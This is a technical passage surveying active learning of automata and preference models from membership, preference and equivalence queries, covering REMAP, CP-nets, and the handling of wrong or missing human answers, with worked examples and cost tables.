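The version space contains too many automata to list, so the learner represents it by writing the answers as logical constraints. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy all the constraints. In *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, Heule and Verwer gave a compact way to write these constraints for labelled strings, which Shah and colleagues extend to preferences.

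For an automaton with k states, the encoding has two kinds of variable:

- x(v, i) is true if string v ends in state i.
- z(i) is true if state i is accepting.

Further constraints ensure that each string ends in exactly one state and that two strings in the same state stay together when the same symbol follows both. A "yes" for string v means that z(i) must be true for whichever state i the string ends in. If the person says that v is better than w, the learner adds the following constraint for every pair of states i and j:

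if x(w, j) and x(v, i), then z(j) implies z(i).

If the worse string ends in an accepting state, the better one must too. An answer of "equal" adds this constraint in both directions, and "incomparable" adds no constraint.

In the river routes example, a means "drive one block" and b means "cross the river". If the person says b is better than a, the solver can no longer propose an automaton that accepts a and rejects b. If the person later says a is acceptable, every remaining automaton must accept b too. The preference can also affect strings the person has never seen, because all strings that end in the same state have the same label.

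The learner starts with small automata and adds states only when no automaton of the current size fits the answers. Finding a fitting automaton is NP-hard, and the search is larger because the same automaton can appear under many numberings of its states. If the start state is fixed, the other nine states of a ten-state automaton can be numbered in 362,880 ways. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) reduce this duplication by requiring the states to be numbered in a standard search order. They also give a method for finding every automaton of a chosen size that fits the data, which would show whether more than one of that size remains possible.

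### Results with simulated teachers

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, programs supplied all the answers and the researchers chose the cost ratios. The results therefore show how the algorithm responds to a given ratio, but not what the ratio is for real people. The experiments described here contained no wrong answers, although the paper also gives a method for handling them.

In the first experiment, a robot moves over coloured tiles. It already knows that it must avoid red lava and reach a yellow recharging tile. It has to learn that if it steps in blue water, it must visit a brown drying tile before recharging. The simulated teacher used a random ordering that respected membership and left about one pair in ten incomparable. Each preference query counted as 1 unit of effort, and each membership query counted as 1, 2, 4 or 8 units.

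As the membership cost doubled, the mixed learner added an average of 2.03 preference queries for each membership query it dropped. A version of L* needed 11 membership queries for the same task. The mixed learner could use fewer, for example at a membership cost of 4, but it asked more questions in total.

In the second experiment, a car learns how long its owner is willing to travel and how far the owner wants to stay from other vehicles. Each candidate sets a maximum time and a minimum distance. Raising the maximum time or lowering the minimum distance can only make more trips acceptable, so Shah and colleagues call such a class of candidates a monotone predicate family. They tested 100 random targets on a grid of possible settings.

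Here, the learner added about 2.4 preference queries for each membership query it dropped. (The paper has "2.4 membership queries", evidently a misprint, since the same passage describes the additional questions as comparisons.) At low cost ratios, the learner sometimes made more membership queries when preference queries were also available. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the greedy choice of questions and partly to a temperature they had tuned for high-cost membership queries.

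The most detailed results are for the seven Tomita languages, small automata often used as a benchmark. Here the teacher always ranked accepted strings above rejected ones, instead of using a random ordering as before. Among accepted strings, it preferred those that stayed acceptable under more of the four possible two-symbol extensions. Among rejected strings, it preferred those that took longer to reach a state from which no continuation could be accepted.

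Shah and colleagues report the average number of each kind of query over 20 trials, but not the total cost. The table below shows the cost calculated from those averages for a = 8 and b = 1, alongside the cost for the same algorithm without preference queries. Both versions used the same number of equivalence queries, which the totals leave out.

| Language | Membership queries, mixed | Preference queries, mixed | Membership queries, no preferences | Total cost, mixed | Total cost, no preferences | Preference queries per membership query saved |
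|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 37.5 | 58.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 16.6 | 138.7 | 132.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 42.7 | 91.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 18.7 | 176.3 | 149.6 | 12.1 |

Mixing reduces the number of membership queries for all seven languages. When each membership query is counted as eight preference queries, mixing reduces the weighted total for only five of them. It cuts that total by more than half for language 5. For language 4, it replaces 9.8 membership queries with 84.3 preference queries, or 8.6 for each membership query saved, so the weighted total rises.

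The difference for language 4 is only about two standard errors, assuming the two query counts vary independently. The increase in queries for language 7 is much larger than the variation between trials, while the small decrease for language 1 could easily be chance.

Mixing is cheaper for fewer of the seven languages at lower ratios: four when a = 4b, two when a = 2b, and none when a = b.

### Why the learner asks too many comparisons

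The loss formula probably explains much of the extra cost. A comparison that leaves all the candidates has a loss of b/a when a is the larger cost, which is 0.125 at a ratio of 8. A membership query that eliminates half the candidates has a loss of 0.5, so the useless comparison scores better. The membership query would have to eliminate more than seven-eighths of the candidates to score better than the comparison.

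The formula can also favour a useful comparison when a membership query would achieve more for the same effort. For the 256 sets of routes, a first membership query leaves 128, while a strict answer to a first comparison leaves 192. When a = 2b, the losses are 0.5 and 0.375, so the formula selects the comparison. But comparing two separate pairs of routes, which takes the same effort as one membership query, would leave 144 sets instead of 128. It takes about 2.4 such comparisons to halve the candidates, so the membership query is the better choice until a/b exceeds about 2.4.

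The historical expert doesn't reliably correct this problem. Shah and colleagues expect it to favour membership queries when almost every comparison returns "incomparable". That works when the costs are equal, because a useless comparison then has the maximum loss of 1. At a cost ratio of 8, comparisons that are all useless have an average loss of 0.125, which is lower than the average loss of membership queries that halve the candidates each time.

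Guillory and Bilmes's rule avoids this because a question that removes nothing has a shrinkage of zero, however low its cost. Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, avoids it too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses information gain to decide whether a robot should ask for a demonstration or a comparison. A learner could divide the expected gain by the question's cost, though it would need a model of how the person answers comparisons.

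The scaling experiments provide a further check using two families of automata. One accepts strings whose length is divisible by k, and has k states. The other generalizes Tomita language 4, accepting strings with at most n consecutive 0s, and has n + 2 states. The table shows what the learner's questions would cost at a true ratio of 8, first when the learner is set to treat both kinds as having equal cost, then when it is set to the true ratio. The query counts are averages over ten trials.

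| Target | States | Cost with setting a = b | Cost with setting a = 8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length divisible by k | 5 | 18.8 | 10.9 |
| Length divisible by k | 10 | 49.2 | 42.1 |
| Length divisible by k | 20 | 82.6 | 47.4 |
| Length divisible by k | 40 | 157.4 | 121.8 |
| At most n consecutive 0s | 3 | 61.5 | 74.9 |
| At most n consecutive 0s | 4 | 110.5 | 138.7 |
| At most n consecutive 0s | 5 | 200.7 | 290.4 |
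| At most n consecutive 0s | 6 | 293.8 | 407.4 |

For the first family, the correct setting lowers the cost at every size. For the second, it raises the cost at every size, by almost 40% for the six-state automaton. There, the learner asks 184 more preference queries to avoid 8.8 membership queries, about 21 for each one avoided. The four-state row is Tomita language 4 itself, where the cost is 110.5 with the wrong setting and 132.8 without preference queries. Preference queries can therefore be worthwhile for this language, but with the correct setting the learner asks too many.

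These totals leave out equivalence queries, which may require more work than all the other questions combined. For the 40-state automaton, the learner asked an average of 22.6 equivalence queries, compared with 11.3 membership queries and 31.4 preference queries at the highest cost ratio. If random tests on Angluin's schedule replaced the equivalence queries, with ε and δ both at 0.05, passing the 23rd test alone would take 379 labelled strings. The number of equivalence queries didn't change with the cost ratio, so including them would not affect which setting takes less effort. But if a person had to label those strings, even a large saving on the other questions would hardly reduce the total effort.

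## Learning when the teacher gives only preferences

Some teachers can compare items but cannot judge one on its own. If such a teacher also ranks the acceptable items against each other, the learner cannot find out where in the ranking the acceptable items end, no matter how many comparisons it requests. Comparisons are more useful if a tie means that two items have the same value, or if the learner only wants to know the ranking.

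### L* with variables instead of labels

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* covers the case where ties are informative. The target is a Moore machine, a finite automaton in which every state has an output. The outputs might be 0 and 1, or "fatal", "dangerous", "risky" and "safe". The value of a sequence is the output of the state where it ends. The teacher prefers the sequence with the higher value and calls two sequences equal if they have the same value. The learner knows the possible outputs and their order.

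L* cannot use these answers directly, because it needs a label for each cell of its observation table. The new algorithm, REMAP, puts a variable in each cell instead:

1. Give each new sequence in the table its own variable, and sort the sequences using preference queries.
2. If two sequences tie, merge their variables into one. If one sequence wins, record an inequality between the two variables.
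3. Check that the table is closed and consistent, as in L*, and add rows or columns until it is. These checks depend only on which cells match, so variables are enough.
4. Build an automaton from the table. Its outputs are still variables, which makes it a symbolic hypothesis.
5. Use a constraint solver to choose an output for each variable that fits the inequalities and any values the learner already knows.
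6. Ask an equivalence query. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher returns a sequence that it misclassifies, together with the sequence's true value. Add the sequence and its prefixes to the table, record the value, and go back to step 1.

Suppose a robot earns one point when it first crosses the river and nothing at any other step. As before, a means "drive one block" and b means "cross the river". The value of a route is the number of points the robot earns at its last step, so the routes b, ab, aab and so on have value 1, and all others have value 0.

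The learner starts with ε (the empty route), a and b. The teacher reports that ε and a tie and that b is better, so ε and a share the variable x, b gets y, and x < y. The table is not closed, because b's row matches no row in S. The learner adds b to S and finds that ba and bb both tie with ε.

The table is now closed and consistent, and it gives a hypothesis with two states. From state x, driving changes nothing and crossing leads to y. From y, either step leads back to x. Since the only outputs are 0 and 1, x < y means x = 0 and y = 1.

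This machine wrongly pays the robot for a later crossing. The teacher returns bab with the value 0, and the learner adds ba and bab to S. The table is now inconsistent, because ε and ba have the same row but adding b to each gives b (y) and bab (x). The learner adds a column for b:

| Sequence in S | Followed by ε | Followed by b | What the row stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | x | y | The robot has not crossed yet |
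| b | y | x | It has just crossed for the first time |
| ba | x | x | The first crossing is in the past |
| bab | x | x | The first crossing is in the past |

There are three different rows, so the next hypothesis has three states, and it is correct.

### How many questions REMAP needs

Every wrong proposal leads the learner to a new state or to the true value of one more variable. If the smallest correct machine has n states, REMAP needs at most

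n + |outputs| − 1

equivalence queries, where |outputs| is the number of possible outputs. For the river example the limit is four, and the learner used two. L* needs at most n.

Let m be the length of the longest counterexample. If the sets of symbols and outputs are fixed, the table contains O(mn²) sequences, so sorting them takes O(mn² ln(mn²)) preference queries.

In the experiments with exact equivalence queries, the number of preference queries was close to 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the final table. That comes to about 1,460 for 1,000 sequences and 19,500 for 10,000. L* would need one membership query per sequence, so learning from preferences takes about one and a half times as many queries for 1,000 sequences and almost twice as many for 10,000.

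A different method could avoid the growing ratio. Once the learner has an example of every output, it can place a new sequence by binary search among those examples. With two or three outputs, one comparison is enough. In the river example, comparing any route with b shows whether the route is worth 1 or 0, just as a membership query would.

### Tests on reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards as a robot works through a task. In one example, the robot must bring paper to a desk without running into an obstacle. Reaching the desk earns a reward only if the robot is already carrying the paper, so the reward depends on earlier events, which the machine's states track. Reward machines usually attach outputs to transitions instead of states, but converting between the two forms is easy.

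*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* tests REMAP on 14 such tasks. Four are errands in a simulated office, and ten involve collecting materials and making things in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP found the right machine every time, as the theory guarantees.

The researchers also replaced the equivalence queries with random tests and ran each task 100 times. As the number of sequences per test increased, the share of runs that produced the right machine approached 100%. Robots trained with the learned machines earned about as much reward as robots trained with the true ones.

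In the tests, the teacher was a program that answered each preference query by running the true machine on both sequences and comparing the outputs. Because it could compute the value of any sequence, it could have answered membership queries just as easily. The tests show that the algorithm works with a consistent teacher, but they don't show that a person could be one.

The program compared only the rewards for the last step, which is one difficulty for a person acting as the teacher. Under that rule, b beats ba because the robot earns its point on the last step of b and nothing on the last step of ba. Someone judging the whole trip would probably call them equal, since the robot earns one point on each. From such judgments, REMAP would learn a two-state machine that records only whether the robot has crossed the river.

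### What the true values add

REMAP's limit on equivalence queries assumes that the teacher gives the true value of each counterexample. To do this, the teacher has to judge a single sequence, as in a membership query.

In the river example, the learner didn't need the value of bab because it already knew that x was 0 and y was 1. The order determines the values when every possible output appears in the table, but not when some are missing. Suppose the possible outputs are "fatal", "dangerous", "risky" and "safe", and the target uses only two of them. Comparisons show which sequences are in the better group, but six pairs of outputs fit the answers, including "risky and safe" and "fatal and dangerous".

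In the next table, the learner already has the right states and needs only to find which two of the four outputs they use.

| What the teacher reveals about a counterexample | Example | Wrong proposals before the learner knows both outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Its true value | "This is dangerous" | At most 2 |
| That the proposed value is wrong | "This is not safe" | At most 4 |
| Nothing: it rejects the proposal without giving a counterexample | "No" | At most 5, since each "no" rules out one of the 6 pairs |

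If there are only two possible outputs, the first two kinds of feedback are equivalent, since "not 0" means 1.

Without any information about values, the learner can still recover the states, the transitions and the order of the outputs. Suppose the teacher accepts any proposal that ranks all sequences correctly, and otherwise returns two sequences that the proposal misranks. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* defines this weaker standard but does not analyse it separately. However, it proves that all hypotheses from one closed and consistent table have the same states and transitions, and that any other machine that fits the comparisons has more states. The learner must therefore add a state after each misranked pair, so it needs at most n proposals.

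The order is enough for some purposes. A robot that only has to avoid the worst group of routes does not need to know whether to call them "dangerous" or "fatal". But a robot choosing between three small rewards and one large one needs to know their values. If each small reward is 1, the robot should take the three small ones when the large one is 2, and the large one when it is 10.

The learner needs more true values if random tests replace the equivalence queries. For a machine with 10 states and three outputs, REMAP may need 12 tests. With ε and δ both at 0.05, Angluin's schedule requires up to 1,806 random sequences across those tests, and someone has to give the true value of each.

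The learner could run these tests with comparisons instead. For each random sequence, it finds a sequence in its table that should have the same value according to the hypothesis, and asks the teacher to compare the two. Any answer other than "equal" is a counterexample. This takes one preference query per random sequence. At the end, the learner asks for the value of one sequence in each group, so with three outputs it makes three membership queries instead of as many as 1,806.

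### When the ranking is the target

If the goal is to learn only the ranking, the learner does not need values. The target is then a set of ordered pairs, as in Angluin's poker example, and each preference query is a membership query about a pair.

The poker learner can also propose a whole rule, such as "the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value". The teacher could reject this with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the rule but loses. Another counterexample is a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, where the first hand wins without matching cards.

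A learner can sort a short list, but ranking every combination of 20 yes-or-no features can take more than 19 million comparisons, so the learner needs to assume that the ranking has a short description.

### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, describes a ranking by rules about one attribute at a time. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, use the example of Susan, a scientist booking flights to conferences. Two of the attributes are the departure day and the time of the flight:

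| Attribute | When the rule applies | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Departure day | Always | One day before the conference is better than two |
| Flight time | If she leaves one day before | A day flight is better, so that she can rest at the hotel |
| Flight time | If she leaves two days before | A night flight is better, so that she can work that day |

Each rule compares flights that are otherwise the same. Together, the rules produce a complete ranking: one day before by day, one day before by night, two days before by night, and two days before by day. Susan's preference between day and night flights depends on the departure day, so the network has an arrow from departure day, called the parent, to flight time. If each feature added or subtracted a fixed number of points, she could not prefer day flights when leaving one day before and night flights when leaving two days before.

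Four questions are enough to learn this network if Susan always has a preference. Each compares two flights that differ in one attribute, which Koriche and Zanuttini call a swap:

- By day, is leaving one day before better than two? Yes.
- By night, is leaving one day before better than two? Yes.
- Leaving one day before, is a day flight better than a night flight? Yes.
- Leaving two days before, is a day flight better than a night flight? No.

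Her first two answers agree, so her preferred departure day does not depend on the flight time, but her last two differ, so her preferred flight time depends on the day.

CP-nets often leave items incomparable. Suppose Susan prefers leaving one day before to leaving two days before, and prefers day flights whichever day she leaves. The rules do not rank a night flight one day before against a day flight two days before, because each is better in one respect. A "no" to a membership query can therefore mean that the second item is better or that the two are incomparable. To find out which, the learner must ask about the pair in the opposite order.

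Ties are harder to include. Suppose Susan doesn't care which day she leaves but keeps the two rules about flight time. She prefers a day flight one day before to a night flight one day before, which ties with a night flight two days before. She prefers that last flight to a day flight two days before, which ties with the first flight, so the first flight would have to be better than itself. Koriche and Zanuttini leave learning with ties as an open problem.

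### Learning a CP-net from both kinds of query

Koriche and Zanuttini's learner starts with an empty CP-net and asks equivalence queries. Each counterexample reveals either a missing rule or an attribute whose preference depends on a parent the learner has not yet included. The learner uses membership queries to find the missing parent.

Suppose Susan prefers a day flight when the rest of the booking is British Airways, business class, one day before, window seat and direct. She prefers a night flight when the rest of the booking is Delta, economy, two days before, aisle seat and indirect. At least one of these five attributes must affect whether she prefers a day or night flight.

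The learner changes the first three attributes of the first booking to match the second. Susan now prefers a night flight, so one of those three must matter. The learner then changes only the airline and class, and Susan prefers a day flight again, so the departure day must be a parent. With n attributes, this search takes about log₂ n membership queries.

The method works for any acyclic CP-net (one whose arrows never form a loop), provided the counterexamples are swaps. For a CP-net with n attributes, r rules and e arrows, it needs at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries. Irrelevant attributes add very few queries because n appears only inside the logarithm. For tree CP-nets, in which each attribute has at most one parent, Koriche and Zanuttini give a similar method that accepts any two items as a counterexample.

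Equivalence queries alone are not enough. Suppose there are 1,023 features other than the window seat, and a person prefers a window seat only if ten particular ones are all present. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. If the learner proposes that the person never prefers a window seat, the teacher can return a case with every feature present. This case is a counterexample whichever ten features matter, so it rules out none of the sets.

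If the learner proposes that certain features are enough, the teacher can return a case with those features and few others. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets would make the person prefer a window seat in that case, so nearly all the candidates remain. Koriche and Zanuttini use this kind of argument to prove that no learner can always identify the target with polynomially many equivalence queries. The learner must propose a CP-net each time, so it can't generally use the majority vote.

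Membership queries make this problem easy. The learner starts with every feature present and removes one at a time. The preference changes exactly when the learner removes one of the ten, so 1,023 questions identify them all.

### Learning a CP-net from membership queries alone

Koriche and Zanuttini suggest that a system could get its counterexamples by watching what people choose, without making them read its CP-net. For example, the system lists flights in an order that fits its current CP-net. If a user picks the second flight instead of the first, that choice is a counterexample to the CP-net.

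Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, doubt that this works as a substitute for equivalence queries. A shopping system is meant to find the best product, not to predict a customer's preference between every two products. I would give no weight to an absence of complaints in such a system, since mistakes about pairs it never offers can remain indefinitely.

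They also think it unreasonable to expect a customer to check a proposed CP-net, and therefore use membership queries alone.

For tree CP-nets with yes-or-no attributes, their learner asks about each attribute in two opposite situations, such as with all other attributes present and with all others absent. If the preference is the same in both, the attribute has no parent. If it differs, a binary search finds the parent. With n attributes, e of which have a parent, this takes at most 2n + e log₂ n queries if the person has a preference in every swap. Otherwise the learner must ask each question in both directions, which doubles the limit.

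Susan's full CP-net has six attributes, six rules and three arrows. Her preference about flight time depends on the departure day, and her preferences about class and stopovers depend on flight time. The table compares the limits for this CP-net with the limits for the same CP-net when there are 1,000 attributes, nearly all of them irrelevant.

| Method | Kind of query | 6 attributes | 1,000 attributes |
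|---|---|---|---|
| Koriche and Zanuttini | Equivalence | 10 | 10 |
| Koriche and Zanuttini | Membership | 9 | 30 |
| Alanazi and colleagues | Membership | About 40 | About 4,060 |

No method that uses only membership queries can avoid this growth. If a person has no preferences, the CP-net is empty and one equivalence query can confirm it, but a learner with only membership queries has to check every attribute. Alanazi and colleagues prove that this can take 4n queries for tree CP-nets, so their method is close to the best possible.

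The number of parents matters even more. Suppose there are four attributes, each with at most two parents. To test whether an attribute has a parent, the learner can try four settings of the other three attributes (000, 101, 011 and 110) instead of all eight. These four are enough because they include every combination of values for any two of the three attributes. If the attribute has parents, the learner then finds them with binary searches.

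If an attribute may depend on all the others, there is no such shortcut. A preference might reverse in just one setting of the other attributes, so the learner has to check every setting to confirm that it never does. With 20 attributes, that takes 10,485,760 membership queries, compared with 40 if each attribute has at most one parent and the person always has a preference.

Equivalence queries cannot remove this difficulty entirely. Alanazi and colleagues show that, with 20 attributes and no limit on parents, there are 1,048,575 swaps whose answers can occur in every possible combination. By a general result, some targets therefore take at least about 435,000 queries, even when the learner can use both kinds. Koriche and Zanuttini's method is efficient in the sense that the number of queries it needs depends on the size of the CP-net, which can itself be enormous.

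Even a complete CP-net does not show which flights Susan would accept. To find the cut-off, the learner still needs membership queries about single flights.

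## Detecting and tolerating wrong or missing answers

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the teacher answers correctly. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, presented a method that learns neural networks from examples and membership queries, and expected that a human expert could answer the queries for most problems of interest. The method worked well on artificial functions whose labels a program could compute. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, report that it learned randomly generated networks with 200 hidden units.

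In 1992 Lang and Baum tried using membership queries answered by people to learn handwritten digits, and it failed. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People's answers to such queries were very inconsistent.

### Why the most useful questions are hard to answer

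A membership query narrows the version space fastest when about half of the candidates contain the item. As the remaining candidates get closer to the target, the items that only some of them contain lie closer to its boundary. Suppose a person accepts routes up to some limit between 0 and 8 kilometres, and the robot can ask about any length. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, ten answers narrow the range to about 8 metres. The robot then has to ask about a route only a few metres longer than one the person has already accepted, and the person probably can't tell whether they would accept it.

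Avoiding questions near the boundary would slow learning. For this kind of problem, Freund, Seung and colleagues report in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* that the error is proportional to 2⁻ᵐ after m questions at the midpoint, but to 1/m after m random examples. However, Angluin and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept's boundary lies.

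The blurs had the further problem that they weren't digits at all. A learner can avoid this by asking only about items that occur naturally. Freund and colleagues analyse a method called query by committee:

1. Draw an unlabelled item at random, such as a scanned digit.
2. Pick two concepts at random from the version space.
3. If they disagree about the item, ask the teacher for its label. Otherwise go on to the next item.

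If a share χ of the concepts in the version space contain the item, the learner asks about it with probability 2χ(1 − χ), which is 50% for an even split and about 2% when 99% of the concepts agree. The learner still asks about ambiguous digits, but whoever wrote each one meant it as a 5 or a 7. Freund and colleagues prove that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions, provided each question gives at least a fixed amount of information on average. The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors.

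Natural items also stop the learner from concentrating on one part of the problem. Suppose the person has different length limits for daytime and night deliveries. A robot that invents its questions could keep halving the range of possible daytime limits, gaining as much information as possible each time, and never learn anything about the night limit.

A learner could also ask about real items with small changes, such as an existing route with one turn moved. These questions would make sense to the person, but the learner would lose some of the power of membership queries, as in Angluin and Kharitonov's result on restricted strings.

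### Letting the teacher say "I don't know"

Angluin and colleagues instead let the teacher answer "I don't know". They assume that an adversary chooses which items get this answer and that asking again produces the same answer. The number of such items plus the total length of their strings is at most L, so three strings of ten symbols count as 33 toward that limit. The learner may take more time as L grows, but only polynomially more.

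Angluin and colleagues use two standards for the learner's final guess. The more lenient one allows the guess to label the "I don't know" items either way. For example, if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the learner classifies it. They show that under this standard a learner can identify monotone DNF formulas, such as "flat, or both lit and paved", from equivalence queries and these incomplete membership answers. The stricter standard requires the correct label for every item, so the learner has to get the missing labels from counterexamples.

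In a model by Frazier and colleagues, the teacher's ignorance has to be consistent. If the teacher accepts a lit, paved route and the formula has no negations, they can't say "I don't know" about the same route with a quiet street added, because the answer must be "yes". The learner has to reproduce the teacher's "yes", "no" and "I don't know" answers.

### Do people answer comparisons more reliably?

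Shah and colleagues cite three studies for their claim that people do better with comparisons. None of the three compares choosing between two items with giving a yes-or-no label.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes preferences as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Shah and colleagues repeat the sentence with "membership queries" in place of "demonstrations". In Palan and colleagues' user study, 15 people trained a robot arm with five demonstrations and, separately, with one demonstration and 15 preference queries. They preferred the second system (p = 0.02) but didn't find either significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). The study didn't measure how many preference answers were correct.

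Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Likert ratings*, asked 73 children and 72 adults to judge how trustworthy 30 faces looked. Some rated one face at a time on a five-point scale, and others picked the most and least trustworthy of five faces. Everyone repeated the task in a second session. People who picked faces were more consistent between sessions, by 0.54 standard deviations for children and 0.58 for adults. But each face appeared in five picking trials and only one rating trial, so some of the gain may come from combining more answers. When the researchers averaged over the whole group, the adults' ratings were slightly more reliable than their picks (0.98 against 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

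In the third study, *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment* (Phelps, Naeger and colleagues, 2015), readers judged ten versions of one chest X-ray, blurred by different amounts. Agreement with the true sharpness was 1.0 for comparisons and 0.83 for ratings on a ten-point scale. It was 0.99 once the ratings were ranked, so the readers could order the images well either way and mainly had trouble assigning numbers. This suggests that absolute judgements are harder than comparisons, but a ten-point scale needs nine cut-offs and a yes-or-no label needs only one.

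Later studies also mostly favour comparisons over ratings. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024) had six observers judge two sets of 50 abdominal scans using both methods. Agreement between observers rose from 0.67 with ratings to 0.79 with comparisons for the more varied set, and from 0.28 to 0.56 for the less varied one. When the observers judged 25 of the scans a second time, four were more consistent with comparisons, one was about equally consistent with both methods, and one's consistency fell from 0.34 with ratings to 0.08 with comparisons.

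*JudgmentBench* (2026) finds that comparisons worked better than scoring against a rubric, although the size of the advantage varied widely between annotators. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports higher agreement for comparisons than for ratings, but its study had only eight participants.

Some papers overstate the evidence that people are more reliable at comparisons than at direct ratings. *Comparative Separation* (2026) credits Thurstone's law of comparative judgment with establishing this, but the law is a mathematical model for turning comparisons into a scale, so it can't establish it by itself. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Carlson and Montgomery in which comparisons were more reliable than expert ratings, but warns that studies of comparisons often don't adequately compare them with direct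 scoring. *Why rate when you could compare?* accepts that ratings tend to be repeatable when enough raters agree and the researcher averages their answers.

The evidence on effort is mixed too. In *JudgmentBench*, the median time was 4.73 minutes for scoring against a rubric and 1.92 minutes for a comparison. The ratio of about 2.5 is just above the 2.33 at which using one pivot began to beat asking about all eight routes, but scoring against a rubric is much more work than saying yes or no. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where 15 art experts judged paintings, the median was 12 to 46 seconds for a rating and 21 to 28 seconds for a comparison, depending on the expert, so a rating took at most about 2.2 times as long as a comparison. Because there were so many pairs, the experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and only 7 on ratings.

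I think these studies give good reason to use comparisons when the goal is a consistent ranking. They don't show that people make fewer mistakes on preference queries than on membership queries, because no participant answered a yes-or-no question.

### Contradictions that expose an error

Shah and colleagues' learner checks for two kinds of contradiction. The ranking can contradict itself, as when the person prefers route 2 to route 5, route 5 to route 7, and route 7 to route 2. It can also contradict the labels, as when the person preferred the prettier route 6, which they refused, to route 5, which they accepted. If we draw an arrow from the worse item to the better one in each comparison, a contradiction within the ranking is a loop, and a contradiction with the labels is a path from an accepted item to a refused one. A single pass over the diagram finds both.

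A contradiction shows that at least one of the answers is wrong (or that the preferences don't respect membership), but not which one. When the candidates are automata, the learner uses the SAT solver to find an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all hold. It drops the answers behind those constraints or asks the user to correct them. If one of three answers is wrong and the learner drops all three, it loses two correct answers and may have to ask more questions to replace them.

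The learner has to check the ranking for loops separately, because a loop doesn't by itself make the solver's constraints unsatisfiable. The constraints just force all the labels around the loop to be equal. In the example, they would give routes 2, 5 and 7 the same label, which rules out the true target, routes 1 to 5.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on one small automaton, the one for Tomita language 6, by flipping a growing share of the answers. The learner needed more queries as the error rate rose, because it had to drop more answers. Lang and Baum's experience suggests that real mistakes would cluster near the boundary, where they are harder to detect than random errors.

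### Errors that leave no contradiction

In the binary search for the cut-off among the eight routes, the last question was about route 5. If the person wrongly says "no", the robot settles on routes 1 to 4, and none of the other answers contradicts that result. An efficient learner never asks a question whose answer it can already work out, so it has no way to check the answers it gets.

Extra questions help expose wrong answers, but not the most likely ones. If the robot asks about all eight routes, a single wrong label produces a pattern that fits no cut-off, unless the label is for route 5 or 6. If the robot asks for all 28 comparisons, a single reversed answer creates a loop for 21 of the pairs. The other seven pairs are neighbours in the ranking, so a reversed answer just swaps them.

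Hoeijmakers and colleagues used a sorting algorithm that reduced 1,225 possible comparisons to about 220 by skipping every pair whose order followed from earlier answers. This made the task feasible but prevented an observer with inconsistent preferences from producing a loop.

With automata, a wrong label may cause no contradiction. For any labeling of a finite set of strings, there is an automaton that fits it, so the learner can fit the wrong label by adding states. It finds the error only if it later gets the correct label for the same string, for instance when the teacher returns that string as a counterexample.

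Checking for loops in a person's preferences also fails to detect consistent bias. *JudgmentBench* notes that length can bias people's preferences. Someone who always picked the longer of two answers would produce a ranking with no loops, even if they meant to judge quality.

### Repeated questions and persistent errors

If a person's mistakes are independent each time a question is asked, the learner can repeat the question and take the majority answer. With a 20% error rate, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 6% of the time. Angluin and colleagues credit Sakakibara with using this idea to adapt existing query algorithms. Repeating the question doesn't help with persistent errors, where the person gives the same wrong answer every time.

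Angluin and colleagues study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which items get wrong labels, again up to a total size of L. They prove that a learner can still identify automata and decision trees in polynomial time if its equivalence queries get correct answers.

Their result relies on the fact that, in these classes, changing the labels of a few items gives another concept in the class that isn't much more complicated. For example, an automaton can use extra states to recognise the exceptional strings. The wrong answers are then correct for a slightly different concept in the same class, and counterexamples help the learner get from that concept to the target. Monotone DNF formulas don't have this property, since a formula that accepts all flat routes can't reject just one of them. Angluin and colleagues handle this by adding a table of exceptions to the formula.

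A missing answer ("I don't know") is at least as useful to a learner as an answer that might be wrong. Any class that can be learned in polynomial time despite wrong membership answers can also be learned in polynomial time with missing ones, because the learner can replace each "I don't know" with a guess. Whether the reverse holds was an open question in 1997. For at least one class, though, learning with wrong answers takes far more queries than learning with missing ones, and the two numbers are not polynomially related.

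Requiring correct equivalence answers is a serious limitation when the teacher is a person, because someone who can't label a blurry example also can't confirm that a proposal labels every such example correctly. Random errors are easier to handle than deliberately chosen ones. Angluin and colleagues describe a method by Ron and Rubinfeld for learning automata approximately despite a high rate of persistent random errors. The method combines the answers to related questions.

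### Sorting first, then finding the cut-off

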